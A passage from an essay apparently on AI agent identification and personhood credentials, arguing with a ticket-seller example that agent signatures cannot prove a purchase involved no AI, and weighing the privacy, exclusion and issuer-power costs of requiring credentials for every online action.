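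A personhood credential is better for limiting how much each person can do than for showing that a person made a choice. Ana can buy only two tickets per issuer, even if her agent buys them without her ever looking at her phone. If the seller mainly wants to stop touts from buying hundreds of tickets, it may not need to know whether she or her agent chose the seats.

### Why a missing proof does not rule out AI

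It is much easier to prove that an agent took part than to prove that no AI did. The argument has four premises.

1. A registered agent has a secret key, and a valid signature is good evidence that the agent approved the order.
2. The agent can leave out the signature and fill in the seller's ordinary order form.
3. The completed form can contain exactly the same data whether Ana or the agent chose the tickets.
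4. Ana has no credential that works only when she has not used AI.

An order with no agent signature could therefore come from a person, an undeclared agent, or a person copying an agent's suggestion. Unless most agents sign, a missing signature is weak evidence that a person placed the order, as with unsigned website visits.

The first premise concerns which software acted, not who made the decision. As on Moltbook, a person could tell the agent exactly what to do. A person could also sign with the agent's key, unless the hardware keeps that key inside the protected program.

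The third premise covers only the form. The seller can also look at behaviour, such as typing speed, but this produces false alarms, as do other ways of detecting undeclared agents.

The fourth premise is the hardest to overcome. A seller could require a locked-down computer with attested software that blocks agents, but Ana could read her agent's advice on a phone beside it. Selling tickets only at a box office would keep software from placing the order, but she could still have asked an AI which seats to buy. To exclude AI completely, somebody would have to supervise Ana as well as her computer, as in an exam hall, and even that wouldn't rule out advice she got beforehand.

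Adler and colleagues raise a possible objection, based on an economic theory of voluntary disclosure. If agents with trustworthy owners benefit from proving that their owners are trustworthy, most of them will, and people will become suspicious of the rest, as they would of a used-car dealer who won't show a car's service record.

This works when the seller already knows it is dealing with an agent. But a ticket order without an agent credential may come from a person, who has no such credential to show. The seller can't tell these customers from undeclared agents, so it can't conclude from a missing credential that the buyer is hiding an agent. The theory would apply to everyone only if people also had an easy way to prove they acted without an agent.

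### Demanding a proof for every action

A site could require each action to come with proof of a person or a registered agent. An undeclared agent would then have to register or use a person's credential. Ana could still let her agent use hers by approving its order as if it were her own. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified account to an AI, and that this might be hard for the site to detect. The rule would therefore make someone answerable for each action without establishing whether AI was involved.

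That could still help the ticket seller enforce its limit and keep out people who had broken its rules, and it would give developers a reason to register their agents. But the burden falls largely on people who have done nothing wrong.

Privacy depends on the kind of proof. With South and colleagues' tokens, the login provider can see which services Ana's agent uses and build a profile of her. A personhood credential avoids this, but sites can still track her through her browser. A dishonest site might also tell her to upload a passport to "renew" her credential. If the more private system is awkward to use, many sites will probably choose the simpler one and collect more data.

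A universal rule would also exclude people. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, have no official identification, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may be unable to keep a credential valid, and older people may struggle with repeated checks. New kinds of issuer could reach some people who lack documents today, but until they do, a site that introduced the rule would shut those people out.

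People who run their own agents face a similar problem because no company issues them an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. An ID that anyone can get automatically would exclude few people but reveal little about its holder. Stricter checks would make the ID more informative, but would also give the issuer more power to refuse people.

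The issuers would control access to much of ordinary life online. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a large AI company that also issued agent IDs could make it hard for its competitors to register. Independent audits and a choice of issuers would help, though each additional issuer would also let a tout collect another credential.

Chan and colleagues recommend asking for IDs mainly where agents could do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions, and still letting agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate. The ticket seller could likewise ask for personhood credentials only for concerts likely to sell out, and reserve some tickets at the box office for people without them.
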